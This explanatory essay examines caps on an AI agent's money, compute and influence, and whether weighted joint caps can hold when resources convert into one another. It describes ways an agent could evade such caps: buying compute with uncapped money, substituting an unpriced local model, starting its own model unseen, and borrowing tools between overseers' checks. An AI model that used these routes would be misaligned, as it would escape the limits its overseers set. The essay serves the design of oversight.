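# Convertible Resources and the Objection to Capping Any One of Them

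## What a resource cap is, and why convertibility counts against it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling other programs, running code, sending messages or spending money. A resource cap is an upper limit on how much of a resource an agent may hold or use. A resource here is anything an agent can hold or use that expands what it can do, such as money, compute (the processing power that programs run on), data, energy or influence over people. An agent's holding is the amount of a resource it has at a given moment.

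A resource cap is attractive because the people who set it don't need to know the agent's goal. Almost any goal takes resources to reach, so limiting resources should limit how far the agent gets. The standard objection is that agents can exchange one resource for another. For example, if an overseer caps compute but not money, the agent can buy more compute.

### Why anyone would cap an agent's resources

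The claim that nearly all goals call for resources comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources is one of these. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs compute to run its algorithms, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) added that it would also benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it acquires the subgoals of getting more of both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into what he called instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate goals serve so many final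 goals that a broad range of agents will probably pursue them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known.

Later work formalized this mathematically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled an agent acting in several separate regions of a universe, where the actions open to it in each region depend on the resources it allots there. In their model, extra resources never make the agent worse off, and they make it better off whenever its best strategy includes an action that requires them. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that in a range of environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open.

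For caps, the most useful statement is a modest one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider an agent choosing among policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. Let Π₁ be one set of feasible policies and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of Π₁. Let V(π) be the expected value of policy π under the agent's objective. Hold fixed the objective, the model of the environment and the history so far, and suppose that the old options remain available with the same value and at no extra cost. Then

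sup { V(π) : π ∈ Π₂ } ≥ sup { V(π) : π ∈ Π₁ }

where "sup" stands for the best value the agent can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Adding options can't lower it.

The same inequality, read in the other direction, is the argument for a cap. Let Π₂ be everything the agent could do without the cap, and Π₁ what it can still do under it. Then for every objective, the cap either lowers the agent's best attainable result or leaves it unchanged. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the amount by which the cap lowers that result.

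Sienicki and Sienicki attach caveats that also apply to caps. The inequality has no bearing on whether a trained system uses its options well. Acquiring resources takes time and can provoke responses from others, so having more doesn't always lead to better outcomes. A cap might even help an agent, if people would have shut down a rich agent but leave a poor one alone. The most important caveat, and the one the objection starts from, is that the two sides may be equal. A cap that rules out a thousand plans leaves the agent no worse off if one equally good plan remains.

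Several authors have nonetheless proposed controlling AI systems by limiting their resources. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes an early proposal of this kind for compute. If researchers could predict sharp enough upper bounds on what a group of non-human agents can do with a given amount of computation, overseers could limit that computation so that humans keep sufficient control while the agents stay useful. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) covers a broader category, "affordances", which are the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system. Examples include internet access and the ability to run code or prompt other AI systems. The playbook advises considering every action an affordance could enable and then narrowing the affordance through permissions. This is hard to do when the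 affordance is money, because the list of actions then includes whatever money can buy.

The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes perhaps the most direct present-day case, describing a "hard resource constraint" on AI agents. Any agent with goals needs resources, so whoever controls the resources has leverage over what the agent chooses to do. The agent doesn't have to value resources for their own sake, only to recognise that it will fail without them. The paper compares compute with food. A person can turn only so much food into thought, whereas an agent with more compute can run larger swarms of copies, with more reasoning steps and more memory, and an agent with no compute stops existing. The paper also counts legal rights and permissions as resources, which seems correct and makes the list of things an overseer might have to cap much longer.

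### What a cap looks like today

Ordinary software already includes simple caps. *Budget*, a documentation page from Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running programs, describes how an operator can limit a run of one or more AI agents. The operator can set a maximum cost in US dollars, a maximum number of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) and a maximum working time. The sample configuration allows 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. When the agents cross any one of these limits, the run stops without a prompt to continue, and the operator has to edit the configuration to raise the limit. The time limit counts only the time that agents spend working, not the time a user spends reading.

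Some of the design guards against evasion. Sub-agents share one budget, because if each had its own, a run could spend N times its limit by starting N sub-agents. Spending also accumulates across all the messages in a session, although a new session starts with a fresh budget. The software checks the limits only between turns, so a run can exceed them by the amount used in the current turn. In one sample message, the run stops at 3.12 cents against a limit of 3 cents.

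Other parts of the design leave gaps. Every limit is optional, and the software doesn't restrict a resource if the operator leaves its limit unset. The cost ceiling counts only responses that the software can price, so a model with no pricing data, such as one running on the operator's own machine, adds nothing to the total. These gaps aren't serious in a tool for controlling bills, but they would matter more if someone relied on the cost ceiling alone to contain an agent.

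### The objection, premise by premise

Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the problem with caps. Money helps the robot because the robot can buy other things with it. The cases for and against caps both start from this broad usefulness. The resources most worth capping are useful for almost anything, and such resources tend to be easy to convert, which means giving up some of one resource to obtain some of another.

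1. Several resources serve the same end.
2. At least one of those resources has no cap, or a cap too loose to matter.
3. The agent can convert the uncapped resource into the capped one, or do the job with the uncapped one instead, at a cost low enough to be worth paying.

Therefore a cap on one resource leaves the agent able to do most of what it could have done without the cap.

It's hard to dispute that several resources serve the same end, at least for agents with broad goals. In principle, the overseer could cap all of them. In practice, the overseer would have to measure each one. Sienicki and Sienicki list computation, information, energy, money, tools and human cooperation, and nobody measures human cooperation well. The natural reply is a joint cap, meaning one limit on a weighted total of several resources, but this requires the same measurements and a set of weights.

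Most of the dispute is about how much of another resource an agent must give up to get around the cap. The conversion rate is how much of the capped resource the agent gets for one unit of the uncapped one, by the best available route. Suppose a plan needs 100 hours of processor time and a cap allows 40. If a dollar buys three hours, 20 dollars buys the missing 60 hours. If a dollar buys one minute, those hours cost 3,600 dollars, and an agent with 500 dollars can't carry out the plan. The premises are the same in both cases, but the cap works only in the second. Whether an agent can get around a cap easily enough therefore depends on the conversion rate, how much of the uncapped resource it has, and what the plan is worth to it.

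Conversion rates can also be terrible where one might expect them to be good. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, used an economic model to study an AI whose only goal is making paperclips. It could turn resources into power by switching on a second AI that specialises in accumulating power. But the second AI would keep everything it gathered, leaving the paperclip AI with nothing, so Gans concludes that the paperclip AI wouldn't switch it on. The result depends on his assumption that an AI can improve itself only by employing other, specialised AIs, which may well be false. Still, buying another agent's services brings a control problem, and estimates of the conversion rate should account for it.

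The argument also assumes that the agent looks for a way round the cap. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives reasons to expect this under certain conditions. If programmers forbid one undesirable plan, an agent that selects actions by their consequences is likely to settle on the most similar plan that the ban misses. For this to happen, the agent must be searching for plans that achieve some result, the domain must be too rich for the programmers to list all the neighbouring plans, and the programmers must be unable to fully specify what they value. Noughts and crosses is too simple a domain, because someone who bans the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is a disguised centre. Omohundro similarly expected a capable system to treat barriers to self-modification as problems to solve, perhaps by building proxy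 agents.

Those arguments are about bans on actions, but a cap is like a ban in that it rules out some plans and leaves similar ones available. A cap should work fairly well for an agent with a narrow job and a few tools, but there is much less reason to be confident in one for an agent with a bank account and open internet access.

### Conversion and substitution

An agent can get around a cap by converting other resources into the capped one, or the capped one into others. If a firm gives a trading agent a fixed monthly allotment of compute but lets it reinvest its profits, the agent can rent processors from a cloud provider when the allotment runs out. If the firm instead caps the agent's balance at 1,000 dollars, an agent at the limit that earns 200 dollars a week can spend each week's earnings on prepaid computing credits. After ten weeks its balance is still 1,000 dollars, but it also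 owns credits that cost 2,000 dollars. The round-trip rate is the fraction of a resource left after converting it into another and back. If the agent can resell the credits for 80% of what it paid, that rate is 0.8.

A limit on total spending prevents that second manoeuvre better than a limit on the balance does, because every purchase of credits counts towards the limit. Docker chose a cumulative spending limit. But such a limit only works against purchases that the meter records. Docker's cost meter covers model responses, so credits that an agent bought through some other tool would not count towards the limit.

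In substitution, the agent reaches the same effect by using more of an uncapped resource and less of the capped one, without any exchange. Docker's software, for example, counts the use of an unpriced model as zero spending. Suppose a task would cost two dollars on a commercial model and the ceiling is 50 cents. The same task registers as zero on an unpriced model running on the operator's own hardware, where the machine's time and electricity replace the money. In the documented setup the operator picks the model, so this is as much a risk for careless operators as an opportunity for agents. The software displays a warning when a model's use is counted this way, and the operator can fix the problem by assigning the local model a price.

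The set of substitutes can also grow. In the model by Gans, the AI can at first make paperclips only from certain metals, but it can invest in technology that lets it use other materials. Spending θ on technology makes a total of r(θ) resources usable, and the AI keeps investing until the last unit it spends makes exactly one more unit usable. Even if an overseer checks that only metal works today, the AI may later develop technology that gets around a cap on metal.

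The two routes call for different defences. Conversion usually needs a counterparty, so an overseer can restrict who may sell to the agent or inspect payments. Substitution may leave no transaction to inspect. It also undermines the condition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* set for compute limits, which is a sharp bound on what agents can do with a given amount of computation. The more easily data or human help can replace compute, the looser any such bound becomes. An agent may well use both routes in turn. In the story on the Arbital page, programmers stop an AI from drugging people to make them happy, so it plans to pay humans to do the drugging, which converts money into labour. After they block that too, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take the drug voluntarily, which substitutes influence for force.

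### Three conclusions of different strength

It's easy to slide between three conclusions that people might draw from these premises, and they need quite different evidence.

The boldest claim is that the cap is useless, meaning that the agent's best attainable result is the same with it as without it. This requires a perfect substitute or a lossless conversion, and enough of the uncapped resource to cover the whole shortfall. The claim fails if any fee or delay matters to the agent's goal. It comes close to being true when the agent has what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a strategy that relies on some resources but doesn't permanently use them up, such as building solar panels that later return the energy that went into them. With such a strategy in an uncapped resource, the agent can recover its conversion losses, and the cap only delays it.

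A more moderate conclusion is that the cap only adds the cost of converting. This is much easier to defend, but that cost can be large. In the processor example it was 20 dollars at one rate and 3,600 at another, and someone who wants to keep an agent from a harmful plan might welcome the higher cost. Delay is also valuable if overseers can use the time to notice what is happening. On this reading, the objection doesn't settle whether a cap is worth having, and an overseer would need to measure how much cost and delay conversion adds.

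The remaining conclusion is that the cap makes things worse by moving activity to where overseers find it harder to see. In American arguments over campaign finance, this is the familiar complaint that political money has to go somewhere. The conclusion doesn't follow from easy conversion alone, because an agent might easily get around a cap in full view of its overseers. It also requires that the uncapped route be harder to watch than the capped one, which varies from case to case. For example, when a Docker agent runs on an unpriced model, the spending drops out of the cost total but the warning remains. If an agent with permission to run commands on the machine used that permission to start its own model, the budget software might register nothing.

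## How resource theories model conversion

Physicists have long asked how much an agent loses by exchanging one resource for another. Sadi Carnot studied how much work a heat engine can extract from two bodies at different temperatures. Quantum information theorists have since asked similar questions about more exotic resources, using models they call resource theories. A resource theory specifies a collection of resources and which of them an agent can turn into which others.

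Tobias Fritz's *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* (2015) gave these models a common form, continuing a project he had begun with Bob Coecke and Robert Spekkens. The project draws on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through their relations to one another. Accordingly, Fritz treats a resource's usefulness as depending entirely on how it interacts with other resources, and doesn't start by giving each resource a value. Lead, for example, is useful in batteries but also a nuisance because it's toxic, so it isn't clear whether its value is positive or negative.

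### From chemical reactions to an ordered monoid

The notation x ≥ y means that an agent that holds x can turn it into y, using up x in the process. Every x converts into itself, because the agent can leave it unchanged. If x converts into y and y into z, then x converts into z, because the agent can do one conversion after the other. When x and y each convert into the other, Fritz treats them as equal. Some pairs may not convert in either direction.

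The other ingredient is a way of combining resources. Let x + y stand for holding both x and y, and let 0 stand for holding nothing. If x ≥ y, then x + z ≥ y + z for any z, because the agent can convert x and leave z alone. A collection with an ordering and an addition that fit together in this way is an ordered commutative monoid. ("Monoid" means that there is an addition with a zero, and "commutative" means that the order of adding doesn't matter.)

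In chemistry, the resources are collections of molecules and the conversions are reactions:

2H₂ + O₂ ≥ 2H₂O

Fritz imagines each molecule in its own box, with a chemist who decides which boxes to open together. A chemist who can burn methane and dissolve zinc in acid can, given the ingredients for both reactions, end up with the products of both. The chemist's equipment determines which reactions count. The ordering therefore describes the agent's abilities as much as the resources, and it changes when the agent learns a new technique.

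The same mathematics covers substitution. Fritz gives the example of a company where Alice can stand in for Bob but Bob can't stand in for Alice. If x ≥ y means "x can substitute for y", the same axioms hold, so his theorems apply to both ways around a cap described in the previous section. The framework treats a conversion as either possible or impossible. It doesn't represent how long a conversion takes or how close a failed attempt comes, and delay may be a large part of what a cap achieves.

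### What conversion can't increase

A monotone is a measure of holdings that no permitted conversion can increase. Formally, it's a function f that assigns a number to each resource, such that x ≥ y implies f(x) ≥ f(y). Some monotones are conserved, meaning that conversions can't decrease them either. For instance, burning a molecule of methane leaves the number of hydrogen atoms at four.

Monotones are attractive to cap because an agent can't increase one by converting what it already has. If f(x) is less than f(y), the agent can't turn x into y by any route, but a larger f(x) doesn't guarantee that it can. There is always a family of monotones large enough that x converts into y exactly when f(x) is at least f(y) for every f in the family. But that family may be impossible to use. Fritz gives the example of computing machines, ordered by which can simulate which. A computable family of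 monotones for these would make it possible to solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can do.

Additive monotones, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), are easier to work with because an overseer can measure each holding separately and add up the results. When holdings are just quantities of a few standard goods, an additive monotone is a weighted total of them, which is what a joint cap would limit. Much of Fritz's paper is about whether an agent can turn x into y when every additive monotone ranks x at least as high as y. Sometimes the agent can't do so directly, but can with a catalyst, in bulk, or with a small extra input.

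### Catalysts, economies of scale and seeds

A catalyst is a resource that makes a conversion possible and comes back unchanged. In symbols, x doesn't convert into y, but

x + z ≥ y + z

Manganese dioxide catalyzes the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide, which is very slow without it. Fritz's everyday example of catalysis is carpentry, where timber and nails don't make a table without a saw and a hammer, and both tools are still there once the table is made.

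Fritz extends the framework with negative resources, where −z means owing z to a "bank". This lets an agent borrow any catalyst it doesn't own, use it and return it. If an overseer checks an agent's holdings once a day, and the agent borrows tools after one check, builds a table and returns the tools before the next, the overseer will see the table but not the tools.

Whether this defeats a cap depends on what the overseer measures. For an additive monotone, the conversion above gives f(x) + f(z) ≥ f(y) + f(z), and subtracting f(z) leaves f(x) ≥ f(y). So borrowing and returning something can't leave the agent with a higher total than it started with. Other monotones don't have this protection. One such monotone equals 1 if the agent could make a table from what it holds, and 0 otherwise. An agent with timber and nails can raise it from 0 to 1 by borrowing a saw and hammer. Real loans are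 also rarely pure catalysis. A rented processor comes back intact, but its hours are gone, and an overseer who cares about processor-hours should count them as used.

Economies of scale arise when two copies of x convert into two copies of y although one copy of x doesn't convert into one of y. Fritz gives an example from the theory of communication without errors. A channel has five signals arranged in a ring, and the receiver can reliably tell apart only neighbouring signals. Two uses of the channel can carry one of 5 distinct messages without error, and three uses can carry one of 10 but not one of 11. Six uses form three pairs, so they can carry at least one of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 messages. That is enough for two separate choices from a list of 11, which need 121, even though three uses aren't enough for one such choice.

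By pooling holdings, an agent can make conversions that no single small holding allows. Borrowing a resource can also sometimes substitute for holding more. In the ring example, a catalyst makes the conversion possible with only three uses of the channel, and the same holds in any theory with a suitable second way of combining resources.

A seed is a small quantity of a valuable resource that the agent uses up to start a conversion. The quantity needed grows more slowly than the number of conversions, so the amount used per conversion shrinks towards zero. Money spent on a catalyst is a typical seed, because the agent pays once and can then use the catalyst any number of times. Even an agent with a small allowance of money might therefore acquire a tool it can use indefinitely.

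These three kinds of help turn out to be all that additive monotones overlook. Suppose that the agent can discard anything, and that enough copies of some general-purpose resource g convert into any other resource. Then every additive monotone ranks x at least as high as y exactly when, for every ε > 0 however small, there are whole numbers n and k with n positive, k ≤ εn and

nx + kg ≥ ny

In other words, the agent can turn many x's into the same number of y's while using a negligible amount of g per copy. Catalysts don't appear in this condition because the agent can exchange g for them. Money is the natural candidate for g, although it's doubtful that money can buy every kind of influence.

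### The best long-run rate

For large-scale conversion, the question is how many y's the agent gets per x. Fritz defines the maximal rate as the largest ratio that the agent can reach or approach:

R(x → y) = sup { m/n : nx ≥ my }

The rate from x back to x is always either 1 or infinite. If some loop turned 100 copies of x into 101, the agent could repeat it at larger and larger scale and multiply its holdings without limit. A loop like this is a growth loop, a combination of conversions that leaves the agent with more of something and less of nothing. If all rates are finite, there are no such loops, and it follows that

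R(x → y) × R(y → x) ≤ 1

The product on the left is the round-trip rate. Fritz compares the argument to Carnot's reasoning about engines. The solar panels that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe as a "cheap lunch" don't contradict the argument, because they take in sunlight. Leaving the sunlight out of the accounting makes a conversion look like a growth loop.

Fritz's most useful result is probably his formula for the maximal rate when seeds are available (Theorem 8.24):

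R(x → y) = inf f(x)/f(y)

Here "inf" is the smallest value that the ratio takes or approaches over all additive monotones f with f(y) ≠ 0. The theorem assumes that the agent can discard x and y, and that the theory has general-purpose resources that, in sufficient quantity, can produce or absorb anything else.

For example, suppose every additive monotone is a combination of two, f₁ and f₂. The values of x and y are 6 and 2 under f₁, and 2 and 1 under f₂. The ratios of x's value to y's are therefore 3 and 2. The smaller ratio sets the rate, so the agent can get two y's per x in the long run. In the other direction the ratios are 1/3 and 1/2, so it gets a third of an x per y. A round trip preserves 2 × 1/3, or two thirds, of what the agent started with.

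The formula doesn't make rates easy to find. Applied to error-free communication, it gives a new expression for the Shannon capacity of a graph, which is notoriously hard to compute. Using the formula on an AI agent would first require knowing the additive monotones, and missing one could make the estimated rate too high but never too low.

### When a single price is enough

In the made-up case, the agent lost value because an x is worth a different number of y's under f₁ than under f₂. More generally, when x and y each convert into the other at some positive rate, the formula implies that the round-trip rate equals the smallest value of f(x)/f(y) over all additive monotones f, divided by the largest. This rate is 1 only if the ratio is the same for all of them.

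Fritz's Theorem 9.9 characterises the theories in which one price per resource exactly describes convertibility at scale, with catalysts and seeds allowed. It assumes that the agent can discard everything and that general-purpose resources exist. Under those assumptions, the rate formula shows that a single set of prices can work only if every round-trip rate between mutually convertible resources is 1. This condition isn't sufficient, because it doesn't apply to resources that don't convert into each other at all. Any two resources with some value must also be mutually convertible.

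When a round trip loses value, each resource has different buying and selling prices. If each y in the example is a unit of money, the agent can sell an x for at most 2 units but needs 3 units to buy one. Any price from 2 to 3 is consistent with the permitted conversions, and the theory gives no basis for choosing among them. The two prices are equal exactly when the round-trip rate is 1.

Fritz calls a single price "an extremely strong requirement" for conversions without any help, but he considers it much weaker when bulk conversion, catalysts and seeds are allowed. Ordinary markets have fees and spreads, so a round-trip rate of exactly 1 seems unlikely there, though the rate might be close enough to 1 for an overseer's purposes.

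Thermodynamics is the standard case where one number is enough to decide which conversions are possible. The physicists Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason derived entropy from an ordering of states much like Fritz's. *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories* (Hayashi and Yamasaki, 2024) summarises the result, which is that an adiabatic process can take a system from one state to another if and only if its entropy doesn't fall. The crucial condition is comparability, meaning that of any two states with the same material make-up, at least one must be reachable from the other. Any theory in which a single number decides every conversion needs a condition like this, because of any two numbers, one is always at least as large as the other. It's far from obvious that agents' holdings satisfy it, since an agent with a large dataset and an agent with a loyal following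 may each be unable to get what the other has.

### Banks that exchange at a fixed rate

Thermodynamics also shows how two distinct resources can be exchanged without loss. *The first law of general quantum resource theories* (Sparaciari, del Rio and colleagues, 2018) describes a box that contains a single particle of gas. One resource is energy, and the other is knowledge of which half of the box the particle is in. Using a heat bath at temperature T, an experimenter can use energy to gain that information, or use the information to extract energy. The exchange rate is k_BT (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature) in both directions and depends only on the bath.

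Sparaciari and colleagues generalise the heat bath to what they call a bank. They store each resource in a separate "battery", and the bank is an additional system that lets an agent run one battery down while charging another. The bank must keep its relevant properties throughout so that the agent can use it again.

Such banks exist only under fairly restrictive conditions. The theory has to be reversible in a suitable sense, and the measures of the different resources have to add up properly when systems are combined. There must also be no free states, which are states that the agent can always prepare, whatever it starts with. When a bank exists, a single equation sets the total of the resources exchanged, each weighted by its exchange rate, equal to the change in one monotone. An agent with access to the bank can use more of one resource in order to use less of the others, which is the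 basis of the objection to capping any one of them. But the same equation also gives the weights that a joint cap would need.

### Entanglement, where conversion loses value

Entanglement is a correlation between quantum systems that no classical description can reproduce, and it's useful for tasks such as quantum cryptography. The standard unit is the ebit, one maximally entangled pair of two-level particles. Two laboratories can use up ebits to prepare other entangled states, and can often extract ebits from those states again. The corresponding rates match in thermodynamics, but they generally don't for mixed entangled states, which involve some randomness about which state the particles are in. If the laboratories can only act locally and exchange ordinary messages, some states require ebits to make but don't allow ebits to be extracted at any positive rate, so the conversion is one-way.

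Ludovico Lami and Bartosz Regula showed that entanglement can be lost even when the laboratories may use every operation that never creates entanglement from unentangled states. Under these looser rules, they found a state that takes one ebit per copy to make but yields only log₂(3/2), about 0.585 of an ebit, per copy.

The second number comes from comparing this state with a certain unentangled state. Any test accepts this state at most 1.5 times as often as the unentangled one, so for n copies the factor is at most 1.5ⁿ. The permitted operations keep the unentangled state unentangled, and an unentangled state passes a test for rn ebits with probability at most 1/2^(rn). The output of an attempt to extract r ebits per copy therefore passes with probability at most (1.5/2^r)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows if r exceeds log₂(3/2). At 0.7 ebits per copy and 100 copies, the probability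 is below 0.0004.

These rates assume that errors vanish as the number of copies grows, which left open whether the laboratories could avoid the loss by tolerating some error. Kondra, Brinster and colleagues (2026) proved in *Very Strong Irreversibility of Quantum Entanglement* that, for the same state, the gap between 1 and 0.585 remains at every fixed level of error below the maximum. If the laboratories try to extract more than 0.585 ebits per copy, or to prepare the state with less than 1 ebit per copy, the error approaches its maximum exponentially fast.

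Borrowing a catalyst doesn't necessarily help either. In *PPT Entanglement with Correlated Catalysis*, Ao, Philip and Streltsov (2026) studied a different class of operations, which includes everything the two laboratories could do locally with ordinary messages. They allowed any catalyst that came back in its original state, even if it became correlated with the output. One explicit state takes one ebit to make and yields log₂(1 + 1/√2), or about 0.772, ebits when converted back, the same amounts as without catalysts.

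### How wider operations remove the loss

The loss disappears if the rules are loose enough. In 2008 Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio proposed allowing operations that create a little entanglement, provided that the amount becomes vanishingly small as the number of copies grows. They worked out both conversion rates for this wider class. The entanglement needed per copy to prepare a state equals its regularised relative entropy of entanglement, which measures, per copy, how far many copies of the state are from the nearest unentangled state. The entanglement that can be extracted per copy equals a number from a testing problem that appears unrelated.

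In the testing problem, you buy a device that is supposed to produce a particular entangled state. After n uses, you have to decide whether you hold n copies of that state or something unentangled. If you keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a good device below a fixed level, the chance of wrongly accepting a bad one can still shrink exponentially with n. The generalised quantum Stein's lemma equates the best achievable exponent with the same regularised relative entropy. Cost and yield are then equal, so the round-trip rate is 1.

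Brandão and Plenio's proof of the lemma had a gap, which put the result in doubt for a while. Lami (2024), in *A solution of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma*, and Hayashi and Yamasaki independently proved the lemma by different methods. Both proofs cover many quantum resources besides entanglement. Bergh, Datta and Khaitan (2025), in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Reversibility of Quantum Resource Theories*, extended the lemma and its consequences to channels that turn classical inputs into quantum states.

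The state that loses about 41% of an ebit on a round trip under a strict ban on creating entanglement loses nothing, in the long run, under a ban with a vanishingly small tolerance. The loss therefore depends on the permitted operations as well as the resources. This should worry anyone who relies on conversion losses to make a cap effective, because an overseer who measures the loss for one set of operations can't assume it will persist once the agent has others. It is some comfort that the rules had to become so permissive to remove the loss. Brandão and Plenio defined their class by what it forbids, and Lami notes that any class that removes the loss must include operations that can create entanglement.

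## When one weighted total can cap several resources

A joint cap keeps a weighted total of an agent's holdings within a budget. The cap holds only if no conversion raises the total, because otherwise an agent within the budget could exceed it by converting one resource into another. Whether suitable weights exist depends on which conversions the agent can make and at what rates. If no such weights exist, some combination of conversions lets the agent increase its holdings without limit.

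### Five conversions and the weights they allow

The holdings of an agent that can hold money, compute and influence can be written as a vector h = (money, compute, influence). A conversion is a vector of the changes in each holding. For example, spending one unit of money on 0.4 units of compute is (−1, 0.4, 0). The rates below are made up and don't depend on the amount converted.

Let money have weight 1, compute weight c and influence weight q, so that w = (1, c, q). The weighted total is then

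w·h = money + c × compute + q × influence

and a conversion v leaves the total the same or lower exactly when w·v ≤ 0. Each conversion therefore puts one condition on the weights.

| The agent gives up | It gets | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 money | 0.4 compute | c ≤ 2.5 |
| 1 money | 0.5 influence | q ≤ 2 |
| 1 compute | 2 money | c ≥ 2 |
| 1 compute | 1.5 influence | q ≤ c/1.5 |
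| 1 influence | 0.8 money | q ≥ 0.8 |

All five conditions hold when compute weighs between 2 and 2.5 and influence weighs between 0.8 and two thirds of compute's weight. The second condition never matters, because the others already keep influence's weight to about 1.67 (two thirds of 2.5) or less. This is because money yields more influence when it is spent on compute first. One unit of money buys 0.5 influence directly, but it could instead buy 0.4 compute, which converts to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 influence. An overseer who looked only at the direct price might give influence a weight of 2. If compute's weight were 2.5, an agent could then turn one unit of compute into influence that counts as 3.

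Fritz proved in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* that the best rate from x to z is at least the best rate from x to y times the best rate from y to z. Models of financial markets often include this as an assumption. *Multistage Portfolio Optimization* (2016) describes a market by a matrix of exchange rates that include transaction costs, and requires that no chain of trades give a better rate than the direct trade. Weights that satisfy all the conditions are called a consistent price system there. To fit the example into that model, one would first have to raise the direct rate from 0.5 to 0.6.

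Now suppose the agent starts with 100 money and the overseer chooses weights of 2.25 for compute and 1 for influence. The total starts at 100 and can only fall or stay level. No holding is negative, so no single holding can account for more than the total. The agent can therefore never hold more than about 44 units of compute (100/2.25) or 100 units of influence. In general, a budget B limits the holding of resource i to B/wᵢ, however many conversions the agent makes.

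Every valid choice of weights gives such a bound, and all these bounds hold at once. The lowest bound on compute is 40, from a weight of 2.5, and the lowest on influence is 60, from a weight of 5/3. The agent can reach either one, and they match the rate formula, which gives 1/2.5 = 0.4 compute or 1/(5/3) = 0.6 influence per unit of money. The formula also gives a rate for turning influence into compute, which the table doesn't list. This rate is the smallest possible ratio of influence's weight to compute's, 0.8/2.5 = 0.32, and the agent gets it by selling influence for money and spending the money on compute.

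### Either weights exist or a growth loop does

The general result comes from the theory of Petri nets, a modelling tool that began with Carl Adam Petri's 1962 dissertation. A Petri net has "places", which hold whole numbers of tokens, and "transitions", which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. Here the places are resources, the tokens are units of those resources, and the transitions are conversions. The example fits this model once its rates are written in whole units, so that 10 money buys 4 compute and 2 compute makes 3 influence.

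A net is structurally bounded if, for every finite starting position, there is a limit that no holding ever exceeds. Murata (1989), in *Petri Nets*, proves that this holds exactly when there is a vector y of positive integers with Ay ≤ 0. Here A is a matrix with one row for each transition, listing the change in each place. The entries of y are the weights, and Ay ≤ 0 means that no conversion raises the weighted total. Requiring integers makes no difference when the rates are fractions, since multiplying weights of 1, 2.25 and 1 by 4 gives the equivalent weights 4, 9 and 4.

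If there are no such weights, there is a growth loop. The proof takes four steps.

1. Weights and a growth loop can't both exist. No conversion in the loop raises the total, so the whole loop doesn't either. But the loop leaves the agent with more of something and less of nothing, and every weight is positive, so the total must have risen.
2. Now suppose there is no growth loop. Let K be the set of all net changes the agent could make by running the conversions in any amounts, including fractions. K is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of each of its points. It is also convex, because the agent can mix two net changes. Since there is no growth loop, the only point of K without a negative entry is the origin.
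3. Let S be the set of pure gains that add up to 1, such as (1, 0, 0) or (0.5, 0.5, 0). K and S have no point in common. K is closed and S is closed and bounded, so a flat plane fits strictly between them. This gives a vector w and a number α such that w·k < α for every k in K and w·s > α for every s in S.
4. K contains the origin, so α is positive. Each weight is the value of w·s at a gain of one unit of a single resource, so every weight is positive too. And w·k can't be positive for any k in K, because a large enough multiple of k would then exceed α. So no conversion raises the total.

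Murata gets the last three steps from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities.

If one unit of compute earns 3 money instead of 2, compute's weight must be at least 3 and at most 2.5, which is impossible. One unit of money then buys 0.4 compute, which earns 1.2 money. Ten rounds multiply the agent's money by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and twenty rounds by about 38. The agent can spend the surplus on influence or keep it as compute, so none of the three holdings has a limit. Whether any real AI agent earns more than its compute costs is an empirical question.

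A cap on compute alone slows the agent's growth but doesn't stop it. If the agent may hold at most 40 compute, it can put only 100 money through the loop at a time, and gains 20 per round. After ten rounds it has 300 money instead of about 619. Murata shows how to model such a cap by adding the unused allowance to the net as another resource. Selling compute restores the allowance, so the agent can keep repeating the loop. A limit on the total compute the agent may ever buy would stop the growth, because selling compute wouldn't restore that allowance.

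The absence of weights doesn't prove that a particular agent can grow, because Murata's proof assumes holdings large enough to start the loop. If compute comes only in lots of 4 for 10 money, an agent with 9 money can't buy any. It can buy 4 influence, but if influence can be sold only in lots of 5, the agent is then stuck. With 10 money, it could have started the loop.

### What each choice of weights gets wrong

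Conversions can't raise the total under any weights in the permitted range, but the choice of weights affects which holdings are allowed. For compute, the lowest permitted weight is the price at which the agent can sell, and the highest is the price at which it can buy. Suppose these prices are 2 and 2.5, and the budget is 100. Low weights are lenient towards agents that already hold the resource. At a weight of 2, an agent with 50 compute may keep it all, although 100 money would have bought only 40. High weights are strict towards agents that could only sell the resource at a loss. At a weight of 2.5, an agent with 45 compute is over budget at 112.5, although selling everything would raise only 90 money.

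If compute's weight is outside the range, conversions can raise the total. At a weight of 1.5, an agent with 60 compute has a total of 90, which rises to 120 when it sells the compute for 120 money. At a weight of 3, an agent with 100 money goes over budget just by buying 40 compute.

As long as valid weights exist, a wrong weight can cause only a limited breach of the cap. If each weight the overseer uses is between a and b times a valid one, the overseer's total can never exceed b/a times its starting value, because the valid total never rises. In the example above, the weight of 3 is 1.2 times the valid 2.5, so the breach was 20% and can't be larger. The breach can be unlimited only if there is a growth loop.

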